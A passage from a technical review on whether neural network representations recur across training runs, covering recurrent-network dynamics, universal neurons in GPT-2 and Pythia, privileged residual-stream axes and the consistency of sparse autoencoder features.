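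However, about 500 of the models, or roughly 40 percent, are adapters for a single language model, Mistral-7B. An adapter is a small, low-rank change to the weights of a base model, which stays fixed, so the adapters all share the same base weights and units. Comparing them tests whether different tasks change one network in similar directions, but not whether retraining the network would give the same result. In this respect they are more like several dictionary runs on one network than several network runs.

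The collection also includes about 500 vision transformers, 200 GPT-2 models and 50 LLaMA-3 8B models. Kaushik and colleagues say the vision transformers and LLaMA models were trained on different datasets from different initializations. But the LLaMA models are probably fine-tuned versions of one released model, because training a model that size from scratch 50 times would be very expensive. Counting them as independent runs would overstate the evidence.

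Subtracting the average removes the weights that fine-tuned models inherit from their common starting point, but that starting point can still create the shared subspace indirectly. If fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, each change is approximately a weighted sum of gradients of the same starting network. Changes for different tasks then come from a common set of directions, so some overlap is unsurprising.

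Kaushik and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in estimating a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks. The error is at most 2/γ times the error in the estimated second-moment matrix, where γ is the gap between the last eigenvalue inside the subspace and the first one outside it. A small gap thus makes a subspace unstable for the same reason that close eigenvalues make a single eigenvector unstable. They acknowledge that the theorem does not imply that a low-dimensional shared subspace exists.

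Models trained from scratch are a more relevant test. Kaushik and colleagues report that experiments with ResNet-50 classifiers and image generators support their hypothesis. Their algorithm takes aligned weights as input, so the result for these models depends on how well the alignment works and on whether the same procedure would also find a shared subspace in untrained networks.

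## Recurrent networks trained on the same task: dynamics and weights

A recurrent network receives its input one time step at a time and combines it with its own previous activity. Its activation vector at time t is called the hidden state, hₜ. In the simplest design,

hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b),

where xₜ is the input and tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes each unit's activity between −1 and 1. Training sets the recurrent weights W, the input weights U and the constants b. The output is a weighted sum of the units.

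The path the hidden state takes through activation space over time is called a trajectory. The motor cortex studies tracked the same kind of trajectory, so neuroscientists can analyze recurrent networks with the tools they use for brain recordings.

The collective modes in this section are mostly fixed points and other features of the dynamics, which are the rules that take a network from one hidden state to the next.

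### Fixed points

A fixed point is a hidden state that stays the same as long as the input does. A single unit that follows hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + 3xₜ) shows how fixed points can store a memory. Without input, it has fixed points at −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The points at −0.96 and 0.96 are stable because a small deviation from either shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. The point at 0 is unstable because a small deviation from it doubles at each step. An input can replace one stored value with the other. If the unit is at 0.96 and receives an input of −1 for one step, it jumps to −0.80, then moves to −0.92 and on toward −0.96 once the input stops.

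In larger networks, researchers search for fixed points numerically and approximate the dynamics near each one with a matrix. A fixed point is stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value. A saddle point attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. Networks can also have slow points, where the state barely moves, and limit cycles, loops that the state travels around repeatedly.

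Stable fixed points resemble the retina's metastable states, because nearby states lead to both. But the number of fixed points and the routes between them don't depend on how the units are labeled, so researchers can compare them across networks without matching units.

### One task, several solutions

The reaching networks in the motor cortex study had different dynamics because their training penalized similarity, but ordinary training can also produce different dynamics for the same task. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 two-unit networks, each from random starting weights, to move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten units of time. Some developed a stable fixed point near the target, and others a limit cycle passing near it. In a third type, the state passed through the target at the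 right moment and then decayed to zero. All three types solve the task because networks were scored only on their state at the deadline.

Turner and colleagues found the same variety in larger networks. In delayed discrimination, a network receives two pulses separated by a delay and must indicate which was stronger. Some networks stored the first pulse with slow points, and others with limit cycles. Both kinds performed well on the training task, but longer delays and stronger pulses exposed oscillations in the output of a network that used limit cycles. The 400 networks trained on each task fell into a few types.

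Small changes to the task or the training can also change which dynamics a network learns. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports that whether networks used slow points or limit cycles depended on the task's structure and the learning rate, and that even adding a time period after the response could change the mechanism.

### Shared fixed points, different geometry

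Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found much more agreement in an earlier study, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 30 seeds for each of 96 combinations of architecture, nonlinearity, size and weight penalty.

One task was the three-bit flip-flop. Each of three input channels occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network must keep outputting the last pulse on each channel. The networks typically stored the eight possible combinations of last pulses as stable fixed points at the corners of a rough cube, with saddle points in between that directed the state from one corner to another.

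Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the geometry of the activity using SVCCA, which applies canonical correlation analysis to the leading principal components. On this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and nonlinearity. The researchers also compared the fixed points by repeatedly starting each network near each of its fixed points and recording where it ended up. The resulting map of transitions was very similar across all architectures and nonlinearities.

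This is good evidence that a collective description can recur when the geometry of activity does not. However, the geometry varied mainly between designs, and the clustering implies that networks of the same design were more alike. The comparison also excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, although these were less than 10 percent of the total. In a task that required networks to add up one of two noisy inputs, the arrangement of fixed points did cluster by nonlinearity.

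Turner and colleagues attribute their different conclusion to their choice of tasks and to their tests with unfamiliar inputs. Delayed discrimination probably leaves a network more freedom in how to store the pulse, because the output doesn't have to show it during the delay, whereas the flip-flop task requires the output to show every stored bit at every step.

### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

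Counting fixed points is awkward when networks use limit cycles or have different numbers of fixed points. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which compares the rules of motion directly:

1. Combine each hidden state with several earlier ones into a longer vector. This history helps a linear rule to approximate nonlinear dynamics.
2. Reduce these vectors to their leading components and fit a matrix A that predicts each one from the one before.
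3. Find the rotation or reflection C that brings the two networks' matrices closest together. The DSA distance is the minimum of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖.

For example, suppose two networks move around the same circle, one by 10 degrees per step and the other by 20. A plot of the states they visit would look the same, but the distance between their two-by-two rotation matrices is 0.25. If both moved by 10 degrees per step but in opposite directions, the distance would be zero, because a reflection turns one motion into the other.

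Ostrow and colleagues applied DSA to 240 flip-flop networks that differed in architecture, nonlinearity, learning rate and seed. Procrustes distances separated the networks by architecture, but DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier could barely identify the architecture from them. DSA also distinguished three kinds of network whose average trajectories had been made nearly identical.

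A DSA distance does not prove that two networks compute in the same way or in different ways. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, constructed systems that differed only by a smooth relabeling of their states, and DSA failed to recognize them as equivalent. They also point out that systems with no such relabeling between them can still have matrices that match after a rotation. DSA is therefore most useful for comparing groups of networks under the same settings.

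### Which runs agree most?

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) used DSA in this way in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, where solution degeneracy means that networks perform a task equally well but differ in other respects. They trained 3,400 networks, with 50 seeds in each of 68 conditions, and stopped training once the error reached a threshold fixed for each task. The tasks were the flip-flop, delayed discrimination, generating sine waves of a requested frequency, and path integration (tracking a position from speed and direction).

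They measured differences at three levels:

- **Behavior:** They doubled the length of each trial, or of the delay in delayed discrimination, and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- **Dynamics:** They averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks.
- **Weights:** They renumbered one network's units to bring its recurrent weights as close as possible to the other's. The distance is the minimum of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖ over all permutations P.

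They then varied four factors. They made tasks more complex by adding input and output channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second output. They strengthened feature learning by scaling down the network's output, which forces the network to change its internal activity more instead of relying on its random starting features. They varied network size while holding the strength of feature learning roughly constant. They also added regularization, a penalty that favors either low-rank or sparse weights.

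| Factor increased | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| Network size | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Regularization | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Harder tasks and stronger feature learning therefore had opposite effects on how similar dynamics and weights were across training runs, but network size and regularization each changed both in the same direction. Huang and colleagues found the same effects in networks trained to predict a chaotic system. The effect of size had an exception with ordinary scaling of the weights and learning rate, where the widest flip-flop networks learned fewer new features and their dynamics became less alike.

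When Huang and colleagues compared two sets of trajectories from the same network, the distances were on average about a tenth of those between networks, so the differences in dynamics between networks were real. Networks with the same arrangement of fixed points can therefore differ measurably in how their activity moves between and around those points.

The results for weights are harder to interpret. Doubling every weight in both networks doubles the distance between them, so regularization, which shrinks weights, would reduce the distance even if the networks agreed no better. For networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divide the distance by the number of weights. With their random starting weights, this normalized distance would fall by at least half between 64 and 256 units before any training. The distance is also nonzero between tanh networks that differ only in the sign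 of a unit's activity and of all its incoming and outgoing weights, even though these networks produce the same output.

The table shows when differences in dynamics and differences in weights grow or shrink. It does not show that dynamics are more reproducible than single units, because the two distances have different scales and the study did not match the activity of individual units.

Huang and colleagues also used SVCCA to compare the networks' leading principal components. Unlike the similarity of the dynamics, the similarity of these components did not change consistently with the four factors. A researcher who looked only at principal components could therefore reach a different conclusion about whether harder tasks make networks more alike.

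### Does the task force networks to agree?

Huang and colleagues see their results for dynamics as support for the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of it for feedforward networks. In their theorem, harder tasks also make single units agree across networks. If two networks match up to a linear map both before and after a nonlinearity such as ReLU, then every unit whose nonlinearity affects the next layer must have a counterpart in the other network. Otherwise the nonlinearity would bend the two representations in different places, and no linear map could match them afterward.

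The theorem guarantees matches for at least m of a layer's d units, where m is the smallest number of such units that can solve the task. The guarantee therefore covers only a small share of the units in networks much larger than their task requires. For a task that needs ten units, it covers all of a ten-unit layer but only 8 percent of a 128-unit layer.

Ordinary training also favors some of a task's possible solutions and rarely finds others. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 networks to add up one of two noisy inputs, using ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All 40 stored the running total along lines of fixed points. The researchers then trained more networks with a penalty for activity that could linearly predict an earlier network's activity, and these solved the task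 with oscillations instead. On the flip-flop task, the same method produced networks that held their memories without stable fixed points.

Such solutions can be close to the usual ones. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, started from trained flip-flop networks and changed the weights in many small steps that barely affected the output. After enough of these steps in random directions, the eight fixed points had disappeared. The hidden state instead drifted within eight separate regions, mostly in directions that did not affect the output, and the network still produced the correct memories. By both CKA and DSA, the altered network was about as far from the original as a separately trained network would be, so neither score alone would have shown that the fixed points were gone.

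The eight fixed points therefore recur partly because of the training method. They are still useful to anyone who retrains with the same method, but they might not recur with a different one.

A low-dimensional description can also recur across training runs and still leave out much of the computation. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied linear networks that must reproduce a number after a delay. The solution with the smallest weights holds the number in one persistent direction. Solutions that minimize total activity instead pass it along a chain of many directions, amplifying it as the end of the delay approaches. Their activity still looks low-dimensional because the last, strongest steps account for most of the variance. But during the delay, the directions with the most variance are not the ones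 that most influence the output. Two runs could therefore share their leading principal components and still differ in the directions that carry the memory.

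## Language models: how far single neurons recur

The recurrent-network studies compared dynamics and weights, but not the activity of individual units. Large studies of language models have tested individual units and found that some recur across training runs.

GPT-2 and most other language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their layers are grouped into blocks, and part of every block is an MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, which computes

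output = W₂ GELU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where x is the residual stream's normalized activation vector for one token. The entries of GELU(W₁x + b₁) are the activities of the MLP neurons. GPT-2 small has 768 residual coordinates and 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its 12 blocks. Because GELU acts on each MLP neuron separately, these neurons are more likely to recur than residual coordinates are.

The collective description in this section is the geometry of a layer, which is everything about its activity that a rotation leaves unchanged.

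### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared networks that differed only in their random seed. They had five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and they scored every MLP neuron in one copy as follows:

1. They ran 100 million tokens of text through all five copies and recorded the neurons' activity.
2. In each of the other four copies, they found the neuron whose activity correlated most strongly with that of the chosen neuron. They then averaged the four correlations.
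3. They repeated the search after applying an approximately random rotation to each layer of the other copies.
4. They subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is the neuron's excess correlation.

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, although they note that no principled threshold exists. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) met this threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small.

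A neuron that recurred in one copy usually recurred in the others. For universal neurons, the highest and lowest of the four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths in their networks.

Many universal neurons have a clear meaning. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word. Others respond to a comma as the previous token, to a token's position in the text, to plurals or negation, or to a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, Gurnee and colleagues found a universal neuron that responds most to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. In later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a coherent set of next tokens, such as years.

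Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active. The inputs to most other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, as random mixtures of many signals tend to. This is consistent with many of those neurons being arbitrary mixtures, but doesn't prove that they are.

The count of universal neurons may exceed the number of distinct reproducible features, because universal neurons often have near-duplicates in the same network. For example, 105 of them respond to the start of the text. Since the matching is not one-to-one, all 105 could match a single neuron in another copy.

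One population-level pattern was very consistent across the five copies of GPT-2 medium. Neurons that promote particular tokens became more common from about halfway through the network, but near the end, neurons that suppress tokens outnumbered them. Finding this pattern in a new copy only requires counting the neurons of each type, not matching them to neurons in other copies.

### What the baseline removes

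The share of universal neurons depends on the baseline as well as the threshold. A neuron that correlates at 0.7 with its best matches counts as universal if the baseline from the rotated layers is 0.1, but not if it is 0.3.

The rotated layers' scores depend on how the activity is distributed. If the 3,072 neurons of a layer were uncorrelated and equally variable, a neuron with an exact copy in another run would correlate at only about 0.06 with its best match after rotation. If instead one direction carried half of the layer's variance and the rest were spread evenly over all other directions, every rotated unit would contain some of the strong direction, and the best match among them would correlate with it at about 0.96. A neuron that followed this direction perfectly in every run would then have an excess correlation of only 0.04.

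The excess correlation therefore excludes neurons that recur because they follow a strong collective mode. This is reasonable for testing whether the neuron axes are special. But the 1 to 5 percent figure counts only neurons that match much better than rotated units do, so the share that someone could recognize after retraining may be higher.

### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through the training of five copies of GPT-2 small. They used 5 million tokens and three checkpoints, at 25, 50 and 75 percent of training. The table gives the share of neurons that were universal under three thresholds for the excess correlation:

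| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| 200,000 | 11.0% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| 300,000 | 11.3% | 5.7% | 2.4% |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the share, a far larger effect than that of the additional training. The shares at 0.5 are also slightly higher than the 4.2 percent that Gurnee and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of copies separately instead of averaging over four. Single scores vary more than averages, so more of them exceed a high threshold.

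Most universal neurons had already appeared by the first checkpoint. Over 80 percent of them were still universal at later checkpoints, rising to more than 90 percent in the last two layers. This persistence makes it easier to monitor a neuron during a single training run, but it is not new evidence about how many neurons recur in another run.

Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero to measure the effect on GPT-2's predictions. Removing all universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing all the others, about 94 percent of the total, changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 could do without nearly all of its MLP neurons, which is surprising enough that the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

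### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream is a harder test for single units, because no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one at a time. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these coordinates recur, using 12 models from six families with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but three used the Mamba architecture instead.

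They gave each model the same 627 sentences and averaged each coordinate's activity over the tokens in a sentence. Pythia-160M was the reference, and they compared it with the 11 other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. For each pair:

1. They used 60 percent of the sentences to match every coordinate in one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate in the other, ignoring the sign.
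2. They kept these matches fixed and measured the correlations on another 20 percent of the sentences. This prevents a pair that matched by luck from raising the score.
3. They rotated one model's axes gradually toward a random basis, and repeated the matching and scoring at ten stages. They averaged the results over ten random rotations.
4. They swapped the roles of the two models and averaged the two scores.

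The average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). It was positive for all 12 pairs, but these all include the same reference model, so they are not 12 independent tests.

The second Pythia-160M had the highest native score of any model, at 0.30. That correlation corresponds to only 9 percent of a coordinate's variance, so even retraining the same design leaves most of a typical coordinate's activity unmatched. Rotation lowered the score about as much as it did for the other pairs.

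After the rotation, the score was still about 92 percent of its native value, so most of the apparent agreement between single coordinates comes from the geometry that the models share. If both models vary strongly along similar directions, any axis in one will pick up some of the same signal as an axis in the other.

Khosla and Williams pointed out that best-match scores are biased toward wide networks. This bias could affect comparisons between models of different widths, but it can't explain the gap between native and rotated axes, because rotating the axes does not change a model's width.

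### Neither arbitrary nor fixed

If the axes were arbitrary, rotating them would make no difference on average, and if training always led to the same axes, no rotation could improve on the native ones. De Varda and colleagues tested the second possibility by using gradient descent to find the best rotation, then scoring it on sentences not used in the search. This rotation beat the native axes by a wide margin in all 12 model pairs. The axes are therefore neither arbitrary nor fixed, which de Varda and colleagues call "partially canonical".

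They found the same order when they matched the models' coordinates with human brain activity. The brain data came from functional MRI scans of people reading the same sentences. Each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, took the place of a coordinate in a second model. With all voxels from the brain's language areas included, the scores were:

| Scans | Random rotation | Native axes | Best rotation |
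|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (384 sentences) | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second experiment (243 sentences) | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

The correlations are tiny, partly because the scans are very noisy. In both experiments, the native axes were about a third of the way from random axes to the best ones.

The team also matched coordinates with linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The native axes beat random ones by 0.02 to 0.05 on average, and the best rotations reached correlations of 0.59 to 0.78. A single rotation could match all of these features at once, which is not very surprising because the features amount to 23 quantities and even the narrowest models have 768 axes. The large gap between native and best axes shows that the features are present in the population but mostly not in single coordinates.

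Averaging over a sentence may understate how special the axes are, because a coordinate that responds sharply to one word would lose much of its distinctive pattern. The result is therefore hard to compare directly with the universal neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues matched token by token.

### Where the residual axes come from

To find out when native axes gain their advantage over random ones, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in seed and data order. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 29 points during training. The average advantage was 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 by the end. Most of the growth came late in training.

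In all but the smallest model size, overall matching between coordinates peaked after roughly 500 to 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, then fell and only partly recovered. The researchers also compared the distances between the models' representations of sentences, which rotations do not affect. In the two largest sizes, agreement on these distances rose throughout training.

Here, a population description became more reproducible while single units became less so. Part of the difference may come from the scores, because the matching score weights every coordinate equally, while directions with large variance dominate the distances. The score for the best rotation also fell after the early peak, so a change in the axes alone can't explain the decline.

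Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, may be one source of special axes. Ordinary gradient descent takes the same step whichever axes we use to describe the weights. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, so its steps depend on the axes. Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1. Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the gradients become 7.1 and −7.0. Adam then takes equal-sized steps along the new axes, which together change only the first of the original weights.

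De Varda and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that Adam could help residual coordinates inherit the behavior of MLP neurons. A coordinate that gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons would then recur across runs if those neurons do.

### Axes can matter without recurring

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found that an axis in image classifiers can be important within each network and still differ from one network to the next. In a test like that of Godfrey and colleagues, retraining the later layers could not undo a random rotation of an earlier one. When they rotated one layer after another, accuracy fell about as much as if those layers had kept random weights.

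But separately trained networks did not settle on the same axes. Brown and colleagues paired the units of two networks one-to-one and found that agreement hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the smallest widths, trained networks matched each other less well than untrained ones did. This is compatible with Khosla and Williams's finding that trained units agree better than rotated ones, because training can make the units of two networks match less well than before but still better than random axes would.

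Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the rest from a new seed. Agreement rose substantially in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each of which has a residual stream. Keeping the early layers might therefore help labels for single neurons stay valid after retraining.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* whether the tuning of single neurons matters in brains as well as in artificial networks. According to de Varda and colleagues, native axes agreed across systems better than rotated ones in vision and hearing networks and in sensory areas of the brain, and were also much closer to the best rotation than the native axes of language models.

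De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require the same units to represent many things at once. A simpler explanation for the artificial networks is that units in a convolutional network usually pass through a nonlinearity, while residual-stream coordinates do not. Repeating the language-model test on MLP neurons would help distinguish between these explanations.

### When units have to match

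Yamins and Nayebi's theorem gives the strongest theoretical reason to expect single neurons to recur. It concerns two networks, A and B, whose activity agrees up to a linear map in two adjacent layers. The linear maps may include constant shifts, but they must send different activation vectors to different vectors.

Consider a ReLU layer with weighted sums z. It sends W ReLU(z) + b to the next layer. When an input changes so that zⱼ passes through zero, ReLU switches unit j on or off, and the next layer's response changes slope. This change of slope is called a kink. A unit is "used" if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its kink and at least one of its outgoing weights is nonzero. The theorem also assumes that no two of the units it counts have their kinks in the same place. The proof then has four steps:

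1. Away from the kinks, each network's next layer responds linearly to z.
2. At the kink of a used unit j in network A, the slope changes by an amount proportional to that unit's outgoing weights, which are not all zero.
3. A linear map can neither create a kink nor remove one without losing information. Since the networks agree up to such a map in the next layer, B must have a kink for exactly the same inputs.
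4. Some unit in B must therefore have a weighted sum that is zero wherever zⱼ is zero. In the earlier layer, B's weighted sums are linear functions of A's, apart from constant shifts. Two such functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so B's unit is a rescaled copy of unit j.

For example, suppose network A's weighted sums are z₁ and z₂, and network B's are the same sums rotated by 45 degrees, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. If z₂ stays at 1 while z₁ increases from −2 to 2, network A's ReLU outputs have a kink at z₁ = 0, while network B's have kinks at z₁ = −1 and z₁ = 1. A rotation makes the networks agree perfectly before the ReLU, but no linear map can make them agree after it.

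The guaranteed share of matches is m/d, the number of units the task requires divided by the width of the layer. No one knows m for a language model. Yamins and Nayebi guess that m/d is often fairly large, because larger models keep getting better at predicting text, which suggests that they use the extra units.

They prove the theorem for ReLU and for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose curvature takes the place of ReLU's kink. They expect the idea to carry over to GELU, which GPT-2 uses. In transformers, their argument applies to MLP neurons and attention but not to the residual stream, because its coordinates have no kinks. The small advantage of native residual axes must therefore come from something else, such as the training algorithm.

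### How wide networks escape

If m/d were large and GPT-2's runs met the theorem's conditions, far more than a few percent of MLP neurons should match across runs. So at least one of these assumptions must be wrong for GPT-2, unless the high threshold for universal neurons excludes many good matches.

The most doubtful condition is that the networks agree exactly. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for networks that agree only approximately, which subtracts an error term from m/d. The size of that term depends on a constant they do not calculate, so there is no predicted value to compare with the measured 1 to 5 percent.

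When a layer is wide, approximate agreement between two networks can constrain them very little. For example, two networks might both approximate the curve x² between 0 and 1 with straight segments joined at kinks. With two segments, moving the single kink from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the largest error from 0.06 to 0.14. With 100 equal segments, the largest error is 0.000025, and a second network could place all its kinks halfway between those of the first and be equally accurate. The two networks would then differ by at most 0.000025, though they would share no kinks.

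This reconciles the theorem with the rainbow model, in which neurons are independent random draws. In a wide layer, each neuron has only a small effect on the next layer, so two different samples of neurons can produce nearly the same total effect. The networks agree more closely as they get wider, but never exactly. The theorem's guarantee for individual neurons applies only if the errors are small compared with the effect of a single kink.

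Redundancy also weakens the guarantee. Two neurons with activities ReLU(z) and ReLU(2z) have their kinks in the same place, so they count as one under the theorem. One run might have a single such neuron while another has ten.

All this suggests that single neurons should recur most reliably in narrow layers trained on hard tasks. The language-model results don't settle this. GPT-2 medium is wider than GPT-2 small and has a smaller share of universal neurons, as expected. But Pythia-160M is about the size of GPT-2 small, and its share is as low as GPT-2 medium's. A better test would train one architecture at several widths on the same text and count the matching neurons at each width.

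## Sparse autoencoders: individual features and the subspaces they span

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret even within a single network. They hope each feature will have a single meaning, but features won't necessarily recur across training runs any more reliably than neurons do.

The collective modes in this section are subspaces spanned by groups of features.

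### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation vector h of d numbers into F feature activations z, where F is usually much larger than d. The decoder then rebuilds h from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, usually scaled to length 1, and zᵢ is the feature's activation. Training minimizes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², while σ keeps most activations at zero. In a TopK autoencoder, σ keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the older ReLU type, σ sets negative values to zero, and training also penalizes the sum of the activations.

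Sparsity can remove the rotational freedom of the linear autoencoder. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one feature may be active at a time. A dictionary with these two directions reconstructs both inputs exactly. If we rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees, the best reconstruction of (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. A linear autoencoder with both units active reconstructs both inputs exactly with either dictionary.

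But sparsity does not always determine the directions. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, four directions at right angles give the same average error however we rotate them. Two runs of dictionary training could then find different features in the same plane.

### How many features two dictionaries share

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They paired features one-to-one across the two runs to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

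Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. The share of features with a counterpart rose only slowly as more runs were compared. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Features that fail to recur can still have a clear meaning. One such feature, which had an alignment of only 0.10 with its partner in the other dictionary, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model could tell whether the feature was active in a piece of text about 87 percent of the time.

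Some reports of high agreement may be misleading because the dictionaries shared a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same random seed. Matches between its dictionaries are therefore probably more common than they would be between independent runs.

### When the data should determine the dictionary

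Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They propose the consistency of features across runs as a standard measurement to report alongside reconstruction error and sparsity, not as a term in the training objective. Their score pairs the features of two dictionaries one-to-one and averages the absolute cosines between paired features. TopK dictionaries trained on language models scored about 0.80.

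The average of 0.80 conflicts less with the 42 percent figure than it seems to, because it could come from 70 percent of features matching at 0.97 and the other 30 percent at 0.40.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose no two combinations of up to k features produce the same activation vector. A 2015 theorem then implies that a rich enough set of examples determines the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features. A TopK autoencoder can meet the theorem's conditions if it reconstructs the examples almost perfectly and its encoder recovers the right activations.

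The theorem's conditions are demanding. It uses a set of k·C(F, k)² examples, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from F. That is 940,800 examples for 16 features with three active, and about 10³⁶³ for 16,384 features with 64 active. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem guarantees nothing for dictionaries of realistic size. Those dictionaries also do not achieve near-perfect reconstruction.

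In a simulation with 16 true features in eight dimensions, TopK dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the ReLU type. The dictionaries had exactly as many entries as there were true features. Song and colleagues then changed the sizes:

| Dictionary entries | True features | Match with the true features | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
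| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

If a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has more entries than there are true features, several entries can stand for the same feature, so each run can be nearly right while the runs disagree with each other. If it has fewer, no run can recover every feature. Nobody knows how many true features a language model has, or whether there is a definite number, so a low consistency score could come from a dictionary that is too large or too small.

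### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Comparing two dictionaries can show how many features recur, but measuring how reliably a given feature recurs takes more of them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on a billion tokens. The dictionaries again differed only in their starting weights.

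One dictionary served as the reference. A feature in it counted as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other 95 dictionaries. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 91 of the 95, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in no more than four.

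Chance explains almost none of these matches. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two dictionaries for Pythia-70m and compared it with the other, no feature had a match at 0.7.

The 75 percent is higher than the 42 percent in Pythia-160M partly because Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser criterion. They compared only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree. The two studies also used different models, positions in the network and dictionary sizes. Allowing several features to share a match gave almost the same result as one-to-one matching.

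The type of autoencoder matters a great deal. The table compares dictionaries that have similar numbers of active features, all for the same GPT-2 layer. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of squared error to total variance. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
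| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU type was the most stable and the least accurate. Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than TopK, whereas TopK was more stable in Song and colleagues' simulation. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to which type will be more consistent on a real language model.

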